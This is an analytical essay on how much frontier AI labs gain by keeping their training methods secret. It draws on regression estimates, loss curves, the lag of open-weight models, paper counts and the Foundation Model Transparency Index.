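The 61-fold gap is between Nvidia and the small developers, but a frontier lab worries mostly about other frontier labs. The study's coefficients imply that OpenAI is about 10 times as efficient as the small developers, Anthropic 9 times, xAI 13 times and Google 6 times, so the widest gap among these four is only about twofold. In a regression limited to major developers' larger models, the widest gap is nearly sevenfold. Both figures are rough, and in the full sample the standard error of OpenAI's effect is almost as large as the effect itself.

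Some of the apparent efficiency of small models also seems to come from computation that the study didn't count. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the efficient model in the 15% comparison, by cutting down one of its earlier models, which had 15 billion parameters, and retraining the smaller version on about 94 billion tokens. Multiplying 4 billion parameters by 94 billion tokens and by six gives about 10^21.4 operations. This matches the study's figure for Minitron, so that figure seems to leave out the training of the larger model. Microsoft's small Phi models likewise learned partly from text that larger OpenAI models had written. Mertens and colleagues do list "teacher models" among the advantages a company effect can include, but a published paper wouldn't give a rival the teacher model itself.

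The study is also much better at detecting secrets that last, because it gives each company one fixed effect for the whole two and a half years. If a lab invents a method and its rivals have it within a year, most of the gain will show up as shared progress or as a quirk of individual models, though even a secret that lasts six months can be very profitable. On the other hand, the company effect includes advantages that publication wouldn't give away, such as good engineers. The 14% could therefore be too low or too high as a measure of what labs hide.

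A harder problem is that a lab's methods affect how much computation it can use. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public data and public model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. But they argue that design research mattered mainly because it made larger training runs possible, since runs tend to become unstable or exhaust memory as they grow. If a lab's secret method lets it train stably with ten times the computation, the regression attributes the result to computation.

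Many methods also work better at larger scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of an architecture that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A regression that assigns each company a single factor can't capture this. Mertens and colleagues did test whether the return on computation changed over time. Their estimate rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the results were too noisy to distinguish the rise from no change.

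The 5,000-fold growth in computation is probably too high as well. The study treats Llama 2 70B as the best model released up to September 2023, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 that March. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around 2 × 10^25 operations, which would make growth up to GPT-4.5 about 200-fold, and even that relies on a website's guess about GPT-4.5. The study repeats the analysis without the 16 models whose computation figures came from that website, and computation still contributes most at the frontier. But the contributions listed for that comparison add up to 1.2 in log-odds, while the listed total is 2.5, which makes this check less reassuring.

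### Progress since March 2025

Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because they couldn't measure the computation those steps use. Much of the later progress came from these models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two have roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o has a capability score of 127 and o3 has 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures from about the time reasoning models arrived. Labs also began to use more computation to produce answers, so the training method doesn't explain all of the progress. When Mertens and colleagues put ten reasoning models back into their data, frontier progress depended less on training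 computation, though training computation remained the largest factor.

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published in November 2026, covers the stage of training that the study did examine. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

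Whether this means that methods now matter more depends on how fast OpenAI was scaling up before. The loss falls by roughly the same amount each time the product of computation and efficiency doubles, so a sevenfold faster fall requires seven times as many doublings a year. If that product had been tripling every year, it would now have to grow about 2,200-fold a year, which no purchase of chips could explain. If it had been growing by 50% a year, it would now have to grow 17-fold a year, which a company might manage with a big new cluster and a few better methods.

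OpenAI may have been closer to the slower rate. Mowshowitz points out that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, then combined two years of accumulated research with computing power the company had not yet used. gw doesn't claim to be certain but considers this the leading explanation. If it is right, part of the steep fall is a one-time catch-up.

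OpenAI's chart can't settle this because it plots the loss against dates. Raschka would like to see it plotted against training computation instead. Pachocki explains pretraining in general terms, as training a compressor on a very large body of text, so rivals can't copy the method from his explanation.

The disclosure prompted another twelve days later, when Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) described this as "responding in kind". This is a small example of the reciprocal sharing that repeated-game theory allows, although the two companies shared results and kept their methods secret. METR also sees Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026, but the change is less clear.

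Anthropic has also released more direct evidence about methods. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less. The figure for GPT-4.5 in the study by Mertens and colleagues is 40 times as high. That figure may be badly wrong, but unless it is at least 40 times too high, a lab can now build a stronger model with less training computation than OpenAI used in early 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the view that computation explains nearly all of frontier performance.

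The general capability indices compiled by METR and the research group Epoch AI show no break in 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, so scores can rise while the loss barely moves. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found something similar in reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose about half as fast as at the frontier of these downloadable models. A rival that obtained all of a lab's pretraining methods might therefore still lack half of what makes the lab's models improve.

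Methods very likely matter more now than they did in the data of Mertens and colleagues, but each lab's secrets may not be worth more against its closest rivals. Both OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have sped up in 2026, and if they found similar methods independently, neither has gained much on the other. Those methods would still be valuable to a company that lacks them.

### How long a technical lead lasts

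*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) estimates that from 2012 to 2023 the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. On that estimate, a secret that halves the computation a lab needs is worth about eight months of the field's ordinary progress.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer another way to measure a lead. Epoch AI puts their average lag behind the best closed models at about four months, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla's own estimate, based on METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete, is 4.4 months. The lag varies with the developer and the task. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo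 was 177 days behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag on cybersecurity tasks at six to seven months.

These lags are only a rough guide to how long a secret lasts. Chinese developers have had less access to advanced chips, so part of their lag would remain even if they knew every method. But comparisons between released models understate how far ahead the closed labs are. Anthropic's loss chart includes three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the November one is well ahead of the company's best public model.

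A method can also spread slowly between leading labs even when its outline is public. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that still receives new comments, notes that OpenAI's capabilities began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. DeepSeek had published a description of such training in January 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, a well-funded lab needed most of a year to get the full benefit of a method it could read about, and publishing a method may help competitors less than its author fears.

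### How knowledge leaks without publication

When a lab publishes a method, it loses only the head start it would have had before rivals learned the method anyway. If exclusive use of a method earns a lab an extra $100 million a month, publishing it now costs the lab $1 billion if rivals would otherwise take ten months to learn it, or $200 million if they would take two.

Staff are probably the most important source of leaks. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers continue to move between labs. They know which experiments failed, information that papers seldom report and that can save a new employer months of work. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such bonuses pay for talent as well as knowledge, so they are a poor guide to the price of the secrets alone.

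Reverse engineering has revealed less. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20 by querying them through the ordinary customer interface. The layer showed how wide the networks were but not how OpenAI had trained them.

A rival can also train on a model's answers. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford paid less than $500 for 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model and used them to train Alpaca, a version of a small Meta model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that this kind of imitation copied ChatGPT's style much better than its accuracy. Imitation works better when the answers include the reasoning behind them. DeepSeek trained small models on about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1, most of them with the reasoning included,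 and the small models became very good at mathematics for their size. Labs therefore have a commercial reason to hide their models' reasoning from customers.

Sometimes a rival learns a lot just from seeing that something is possible. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining in any detail how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which had comparable scores on many tests.

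Data recipes seem to leak least by these routes, unless a departing employee takes one, since neither a model's answers nor its weights reveal them. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none included its data recipe, so even companies that give their models away withhold the recipe, perhaps partly because they fear copyright suits. But if the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han measured carries over to large models, which they doubt, publishing a data recipe would also give away one of a lab's most valuable secrets.

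### Whether companies publish less when rivals benefit

All these estimates concern what secrets are worth, and companies might not act on them. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) examines how companies do act, using about 800,000 scientific papers by companies from 1980 to 2015 and the patents that cited them. A citation from a company's own patent suggests that the company used its research in an invention, while one from a competitor's patent suggests a spillover, meaning that the competitor benefited without paying.

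Companies produced more research when their own inventions drew on it and less when their rivals' inventions did. The study also concluded that companies that become more sensitive to rivals' use of their science are likely to devote a smaller share of their research and development to science. This pattern is what a theory of proprietary costs would predict, and it holds across many industries and several decades.

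The finding only partly applies to AI labs. Arora and his co-authors measured research by counting papers, and that count falls whether a company does less research or just publishes less of it. Frontier labs are spending more on research than ever, so any fall in their papers would have to come from publishing less of it. Patent citations would also miss most of the knowledge that passes between AI labs, because a lab can use a rival's training method without filing a patent.

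## Counts of published papers and of details missing from model reports

If proprietary costs drive companies' decisions, frontier labs should publish fewer papers as their research becomes more valuable, and keep publishing whatever helps their rivals least. Several groups of researchers have counted papers to see whether companies are publishing less. Companies' share of papers at AI conferences fell modestly after about 2020. The leading labs have cut back much more on what they reveal about their best models, a change that paper counts hardly show.

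### Company papers at conferences

AI researchers present much of their most important work at annual peer-reviewed conferences. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined about 49,800 papers published at ten of these conferences between 1998 and 2022. They identified each paper's funders from its acknowledgements and counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as industry. The share of papers with industry funding rose from less than 2% in 2015 to about 11% in 2020, then fell to about 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas report the fall as 14% of the 2020 share, which is roughly one and a half percentage points.

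Companies may have funded more papers in 2022 than in 2020 despite this small decline. They did if the total number of papers at the conferences grew by at least 17%.

Acknowledgements also show more about who pays for university research than about companies' own research, because Google's employees have little reason to thank Google for a grant. The sample leaves out NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, because the researchers' database didn't cover it. It ends in 2022, a few months before OpenAI released GPT-4 without explaining how it had trained the model.

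Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies are publishing their papers outside conferences, as Meta did with its report on LLaMA and OpenAI with its report on GPT-4. A lab that publishes for its reputation can apparently get attention by putting papers on its own website. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, the median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers with no funding. From 2021, researchers cited industry-funded papers more often than expected from their number, even as their share of papers was falling.

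Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, extracted authors' affiliations from the papers themselves, which avoided the gaps in bibliographic databases. Of the 20,549 papers they collected from two conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, from 2010 to 2023, 1,919 had authors from both companies and universities. The share of these joint papers rose from about 2017, peaked around 2020 and 2021, and then fell. Microsoft Research Asia had the most, with 612, followed by Alibaba with 544. Meta had 98 and Google 57. Amazon was tenth with 21, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in the top ten. The ranking covers only joint papers at two conferences over 14 years, so it is a poor guide to how much any of these companies publishes now.

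The decline looks much steeper among the most cited papers. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, covers the 100 most cited AI papers from each year. Companies without university co-authors produced 17 of them in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only six in 2024. Papers that companies write with universities are counted separately. With these joint papers included, Google had authors on seven of the 2024 papers and Microsoft on five. The 2024 list may change as newer papers collect citations.

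### Which topics companies write about

The theory also predicts something about subject matter, since a company should be more willing to publish work that rivals can't use. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors from five companies and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them by topic. When authors came from several institutions, each institution got credit in proportion to its number of authors. The totals for all generative AI research, adjusted in this way, were:

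| Institution | Citations per paper | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| Six universities together | 22 | 3,578 | 78,858 |

The five companies wrote 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations. When Strauss and colleagues describe research as concentrated in a few companies, they mainly mean this share of citations. The universities wrote many more papers than the companies did, and Google wrote nearly two thirds of the companies' papers.

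These totals depend heavily on where the researchers looked. Their main database, OpenAlex, contains no papers from Anthropic, so they gathered Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites. They didn't do the same for Meta, so its 64 papers are probably an undercount. They also note that their data leave out the roughly 13,000 citations to OpenAI's 2022 paper on training GPT-3 with human feedback. Adding them would raise OpenAI's citation total by nearly three quarters.

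Most of the companies' safety research concerns what they do before release, mainly alignment, which here means training models with human or AI feedback, and testing and evaluation. Universities have much more influence than the companies in research on ethics and bias. Only 4% of company papers deal with what Strauss and colleagues consider high-risk areas of use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of university papers. The companies had eight papers on misinformation and the universities had 53.

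Those percentages may be too low, because the researchers found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. The medical keywords included "hospital" and "clinician", so the search could easily have missed a paper about using a chatbot to diagnose skin cancer. But the researchers used the same search for company and university papers, so the method is less likely to explain the gap between them.

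Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap largely to commercial incentives. A company that documents how its product misleads patients may create evidence for a lawsuit. This legal risk, unlike the fear of helping rivals, is a reason to withhold even results that no rival could use. The companies' preference for alignment research also fits the theory of proprietary costs less well than it first appears, because that research includes training with human feedback, which rivals can use to improve their products.

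The study found some decline in publications from 2023 to 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues cite a press report that DeepMind was holding back papers for competitive reasons. But DeepMind was also changing from a research lab into the developer of Google's Gemini models, so its staff may simply have had less time to write papers.

### Details published with models

Until about 2022, labs that announced a large language model usually explained in some detail how they had trained it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of parameters and layers, the number of training tokens, the mix of data sources, and the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Google kept the weights of its 2022 model PaLM private but published a long paper on how it had trained the model.

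Nine prominent models of this type came out between 2020 and 2022. Their developers almost always published the architecture, the training procedure and the hyperparameters (settings that engineers choose before training starts). They less often released things that a rival could simply copy. Five of the nine models came without training code, and only GPT-NeoX-20B, from the volunteer research group EleutherAI, came with its full training dataset.

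Other developers used these details. EleutherAI based its settings on GPT-3's because it couldn't afford to search for its own. A rough estimate from 2022 is that knowing all the settings saves about 8% of the computation needed to copy a model like GPT-3, with a 90% range of 1% to 20%. By the same estimate, GPT-3's training code would have saved EleutherAI about two months but Meta only about two weeks, because Meta had far more staff to write its own. If these figures are roughly right, a leading lab helped its strongest rivals very little by publishing its settings, at a time when it earned very little from language models.

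OpenAI broke with this custom in March 2023. Its report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training computation, dataset and training method.

By 2025 such omissions were normal. Stanford HAI uses Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes models that advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or had historical significance. Of the 95 models from 2025, 80 came without training code and only four had open-source training code. The other 11 had code with restrictions on its use, or a status that Epoch AI couldn't determine. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had unreleased code.

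Many of the 80 models came from companies that do release weights. Unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release in 2025, after access through a paid or free programming interface, which accounted for 45 models. Someone who downloads such a model can run and modify it even if they cannot repeat the training.

Stanford HAI gives no comparable count for other details. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for "several" of their most resource-intensive models. Elsewhere in the chapter, it says that frontier labs have stopped reporting parameter counts altogether. Disclosure is clearly declining, but these statements aren't enough to calculate what share of frontier models still has a published dataset size, for example.

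The figure of 80 out of 95 covers every developer in the database, including many that are nowhere near the frontier. Part of the change since 2020 may reflect a shift in who builds notable models. Companies alone produced 87 of those released in 2025, and universities alone produced one. If universities are more willing than companies to release code, the share of models with open code would fall as universities built fewer of them, even if no company changed its policy. The total also changes as Epoch AI adds models. The full chapter counts 50 notable American models from 2025, while Stanford HAI's web summary of the same chapter counts 59.

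Missing details distort other statistics about AI. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but the labs that train some of the largest models no longer report theirs, and Stanford HAI thinks the true numbers have probably risen. Outsiders can still estimate training computation from a company's hardware or from a model's architecture and data. When it knows neither, Epoch AI sometimes infers the computation from the model's benchmark scores. Such an estimate can't be used to find out how much of a model's performance comes from computation.

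The missing details about datasets may matter most. xAI's Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters as OLMo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, yet OLMo does about as well on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI credits this to careful pruning and selection of data, which a model's weights don't reveal.

### Better documentation in conference papers

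Conference papers, by contrast, have become more open. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, analysed all 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024, this time including NeurIPS. They used language models to check each paper for seven things that help others repeat an experiment, such as code, public data and a description of the hardware. Among the 52,328 papers that reported experiments, the share with both code and public data rose from 11% to 64%, and the share with at least five of the seven items rose from 8% to 43%.

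From these figures, Coakley and colleagues estimate that 64% of the papers from 2024 are reproducible, up from 28% in 2014. They didn't repeat any experiments themselves. An earlier team had managed to reproduce six out of seven papers that shared code and data, and five out of 15 that shared only data. In 2024, 64% of papers were in the first group and 27% in the second, so

0.64 × 6/7 + 0.27 × 5/15 ≈ 0.64.

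The first rate comes from only seven papers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 97%. The rise in sharing is much better established than the level of reproducibility.

The definition of "sharing" here is loose, though. A paper counts as having open code if it mentions a link to some, whether or not the link works or the code is complete. It counts as having open data if it uses a well-known public dataset, so a lab could test a secret model on a public benchmark and still meet this condition.

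Coakley and colleagues also compared papers that had at least one industry author with papers by academics alone. For each item, conference and year, they checked which group documented the item more often. Industry papers did in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, with one tie, a difference that could easily be chance. Academic papers were better documented until 2017, but industry papers have been since 2018.

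Over much of the same period, industry's share of the papers fell from the peak it reached between 2018 and 2021. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now submit mainly work whose code no longer gives them an edge, or research that is essentially academic. If so, the improvement is partly due to selection, because companies have no reason to hide the code for results they consider harmless to release, and they keep the results they want to protect out of conferences. That would be consistent with companies weighing the disadvantages of disclosure paper by paper.

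Most of the industry still publishes research at the five conferences, however. They published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. Industry's share has fallen recently but was still higher in 2024 than in 2014, so companies must have contributed to more than ten times as many papers as a decade earlier.

### How paper counts can rise as frontier disclosure ends

A lab can publish more every year and still reveal less about its best models. The figures below are for an invented lab:

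| | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects completed | 150 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Papers published | 100 | 140 | 200 |
| Papers published with code | 40 | 84 | 150 |
| Papers explaining how it trained its best model | 10 | 2 | 0 |

This lab publishes twice as many papers as in 2020, and the share with code has risen from 40% to 75%, so by the usual measures it has become more open. But it now publishes only 20% of its projects, down from 67%, and nothing about how it trains its best model. Outsiders can see the number of papers and the share with code (the second and third rows). They have to read the papers to fill in the last row, and they can't fill in the first because the lab doesn't announce its unpublished projects.

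A count can also understate the lab's openness. If the lab published 50 fewer minor papers but released one complete account of its best model, it would appear less open even though it had disclosed more than in the previous five years.

Much of this happens because the counts include papers on any subject. A large company may publish on weather forecasting, robot arms or the mathematics of learning, and each of these papers counts as much as one on pretraining its flagship model. Strauss and colleagues removed some of the irrelevant papers by counting only those on generative AI, but a study of a small, old model still counts as much as a study of the company's newest one.

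Counts also miss research that companies publish in other forms. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, says in a Chinese news report (许 2026, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*) that many AI companies prefer blog posts and technical reports because peer review can take months or years. Ghosh thinks the venue matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check the work and build on it. Moonshot AI's study of Muon was very useful to rivals, whether or not it ever appeared at a conference. Strauss and colleagues included research posts from OpenAI and Anthropic in their count, but left out system cards, which are often the main public documents about a frontier model.

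The available counts are also old for this field. Gnewuch and Ruas's count stops in 2022, Yamauchi and Katsurai's in 2023, Coakley and colleagues' in 2024, and Strauss and colleagues' in March 2025. None covers 2026, when the leading labs' methods probably became more valuable.

Researchers could get a better measure by taking each company's best model in a given year, listing what an outsider would need to know to train it again, and checking how much of the list the company had published. GPT-3 would score well on architecture and settings but badly on code and data. GPT-4 would score close to zero on all four, regardless of how many other papers OpenAI published that year.

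## Transparency indices and which companies cooperate with them

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies against a similar checklist. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index rates what each company discloses about its flagship foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model that other products build on. The checklist has 100 items, and about a third of them cover how the company made the model. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. Far fewer companies helped the researchers in 2025 than the year before.

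### How the researchers score a company

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 100 indicators, each with a name, a one-line definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. They fall into three groups. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover the data, computation and methods that went into the model. Another 30 cover the model's properties, capabilities, risks and release. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover how people use the model and how the company polices that use.

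For the first edition, the researchers gathered public information themselves. Since 2024 they have asked each company to write a report that answers all 100 indicators, which gives it a chance to disclose new information. In 2025 companies had four weeks, with up to two more on request. Six important companies sent no report, so the researchers searched those companies' websites, system cards, papers and regulatory filings with the help of an AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight.

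Two researchers then scored every answer independently, giving one point or none. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Every company, including those that had sent no report, received its draft scores and could object or disclose more. These exchanges raised the average score by almost 10 points, so a company that doesn't reply can end up with a much lower score.

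The first indicator on the list, "data acquisition methods", shows how strict the scoring can be. It covers the methods a developer uses to acquire data for its model. OpenAI's answer for its o3 model, taken from the system card and printed in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, described the training data as diverse, "including" public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. The researchers scored this answer 0. One weakness is the word "including", because readers can't tell whether the list is complete. OpenAI doesn't say, for example, whether it used text written by other AI models, which the researchers treat as a separate method. Judging by the definition, a complete list of methods would have been enough, even if it named no datasets.

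### What companies withhold

| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
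| Alibaba | – | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | – | 14 | Researchers |

Companies disclose least about their training data, their training computation, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. On average they earned 15% of the points for the properties of their data, such as its size and languages, and 26% for computation. The companies that disclosed least about computation made the models that probably took the most. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, said how much computation their final training run took. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 upstream points.

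By contrast, 12 of the 13 companies published results from tests of their model's capabilities. The economic theory predicts this, since companies can advertise a model's quality with test results, while publishing training details would reveal their methods. But only two companies published enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat the tests. None said how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, although such overlap makes a model look better than it is. Buyers don't seem to treat these omissions as a bad sign, because if they did, companies would have more reason to publish the missing information.

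Wan and colleagues point out that IBM earned every upstream point while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. They conclude that transparency depends mostly on how much each company cares about it, and less on pressures that affect the whole industry. This underrates differences in what the companies have to lose. IBM put the total cost of its model, which has 8 billion parameters, at $10 million, and only $2 million of that went on the final pretraining run. Writer put its own total at $7 to $8 million. A frontier developer would learn little from either recipe. IBM's 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything when its secrets are cheap, but OpenAI's secrets are probably worth far more. (Stanford's AI institute also has a partnership with IBM. Wan and colleagues say that this didn't affect the results, and anyone can check the scoring because the reports are public.)

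Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a high score either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all offered their flagship models for download, and their scores averaged 30.

### How much of the decline is like for like

The average fell 17 points mostly because the researchers scored a different set of companies. The four newcomers in 2025 averaged under 22, while the five developers that dropped out after 2024 had averaged about 63. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell only from about 55 to 49.

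The questions also changed. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept all 100 indicators from 2023, but the 2025 edition kept only nine unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55 new ones. Many requirements became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing several of its model's capabilities in general terms, but now it must list the ones it deliberately trained for. Some requirements became easier. Companies now need to name only their five largest data sources of each type, and they can earn a point for energy use by explaining that a supplier holds the figures. Wan and colleagues don't estimate the net effect, and a fall of six points is small enough that the new questions could account for all of it.

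The four frontier developers with scores from both years fell further, by 13.5 points on average, but most of that came from Meta and OpenAI. For these companies there is better evidence than the totals, because Wan and colleagues list cases in which a company stopped disclosing something it had disclosed a year earlier:

- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 and named nobody in 2025. It also gave much less detail about how it enforces its usage rules.
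- Meta said in 2024 that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2025 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use but not the number of chips. It also stopped describing the stages of training and the objective of each.
- AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had disclosed that it trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, along with its training computation and energy use. It withheld all three in 2025.

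These losses don't depend on the new questions or the new companies, but they vary in importance. OpenAI's use of Azure was common knowledge, while the stages of training are closer to the method itself. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship at the time, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). That decision accounts for much of Meta's fall, because the researchers score a single model each year and one poorly documented release can lower a company's score by dozens of points. Mistral's fall of 37 points partly reflects a switch of flagship from a downloadable model to a closed one.

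Some losses of detail don't affect a company's transparency score. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave exact numbers for two types of chip, 768 and 2,048. In 2025 it said it had used about 1,500 chips of three types, and it received the same credit.

The index also excludes anything a company tells outsiders in confidence. According to Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices*, recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly direct information to private recipients. A company that published less but showed evaluators more would get a lower score.

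The December 2025 edition was still the latest a year later. Wan and colleagues expect a new European requirement to publish a summary of training data to raise scores in the next one. That edition would be a useful test of the requirement's effect, because companies have disclosed very little about data in all three editions so far.

### Openness or effort

Cooperation fell more clearly than the scores did. In 2024, 14 of the developers the researchers contacted wrote reports, or 74%. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only seven of the 23 companies contacted in 2025 did, or 30%. All seven had also taken part in 2024. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the pool of companies changed, but among the nine companies scored in both years, the number that wrote reports fell from nine to seven.

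Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined. One company that declined said it wasn't an AI developer, and another said it was too busy. A third said that this kind of transparency doesn't suit companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

Only Anthropic and Mistral stopped writing reports. Anthropic still cooperated with the researchers, and its staff corresponded with them at length about the draft scores. Its final entry lists information on 27 indicators as withheld because it is proprietary. This answer has some value because outsiders at least learn that the company has something to withhold.

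The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that didn't averaged 25. One explanation is that open companies are more willing to take part. Another is that taking part raises the score, because employees know where the information is and can release more of it.

Wan and colleagues tried to separate a company's openness from the effect of writing its own report. They used six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or the model's terms of use, which an outsider can find as easily as an employee can. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5. The companies that took part therefore seem more open, but the difference is much smaller than the twofold gap in total scores. The rest of the gap probably comes from effort and from new disclosures. IBM's staff, for instance, copied the format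 of the researchers' sample answers almost throughout.

The comparison also depends heavily on IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. The other companies that wrote their own reports averaged only 36.5. Anthropic, which let the researchers write its report, scored higher than Google, Amazon, OpenAI or Meta. Writing a report helps a company's score, but it can't make up for withholding training details.

Effort and openness are also hard to separate in principle, because a company's report can itself disclose new information. In 2024 companies used their reports to disclose new information on 16.6 indicators, on average. Something similar happened in 2025 with the protection of model weights against theft. An earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House to take certain security measures, including this one, had published nothing about it. After the index team asked,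 eight of the 13 companies it scored had published enough to earn the point. They included Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other things. Apparently some information stays private only because nobody has asked a company for it directly. Requests work best when the information is easy to provide, such as a general account of security measures.

### Why large companies score in the middle

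Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. They scored between 31 and 46 in 2025, while the whole field ranged from 14 to 95. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. (They place the five in fourth to eighth position, although by the published scores DeepSeek's 32 pushes Meta down to ninth.)

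The index's history partly supports this. Amazon rose from last place in 2023, with 12 points, to a score of 41 the next year. Meta came first in 2023, but its score has since fallen by 23 points.

But a company could also end up in the middle without caring about its rank. If it publishes what it loses little by disclosing, such as usage policies and safety tests, and withholds what would help its rivals, it will earn many downstream points and few upstream ones. The five companies' scores fit this pattern, as they were considerably lower than the other companies' on upstream indicators and slightly higher on downstream ones.

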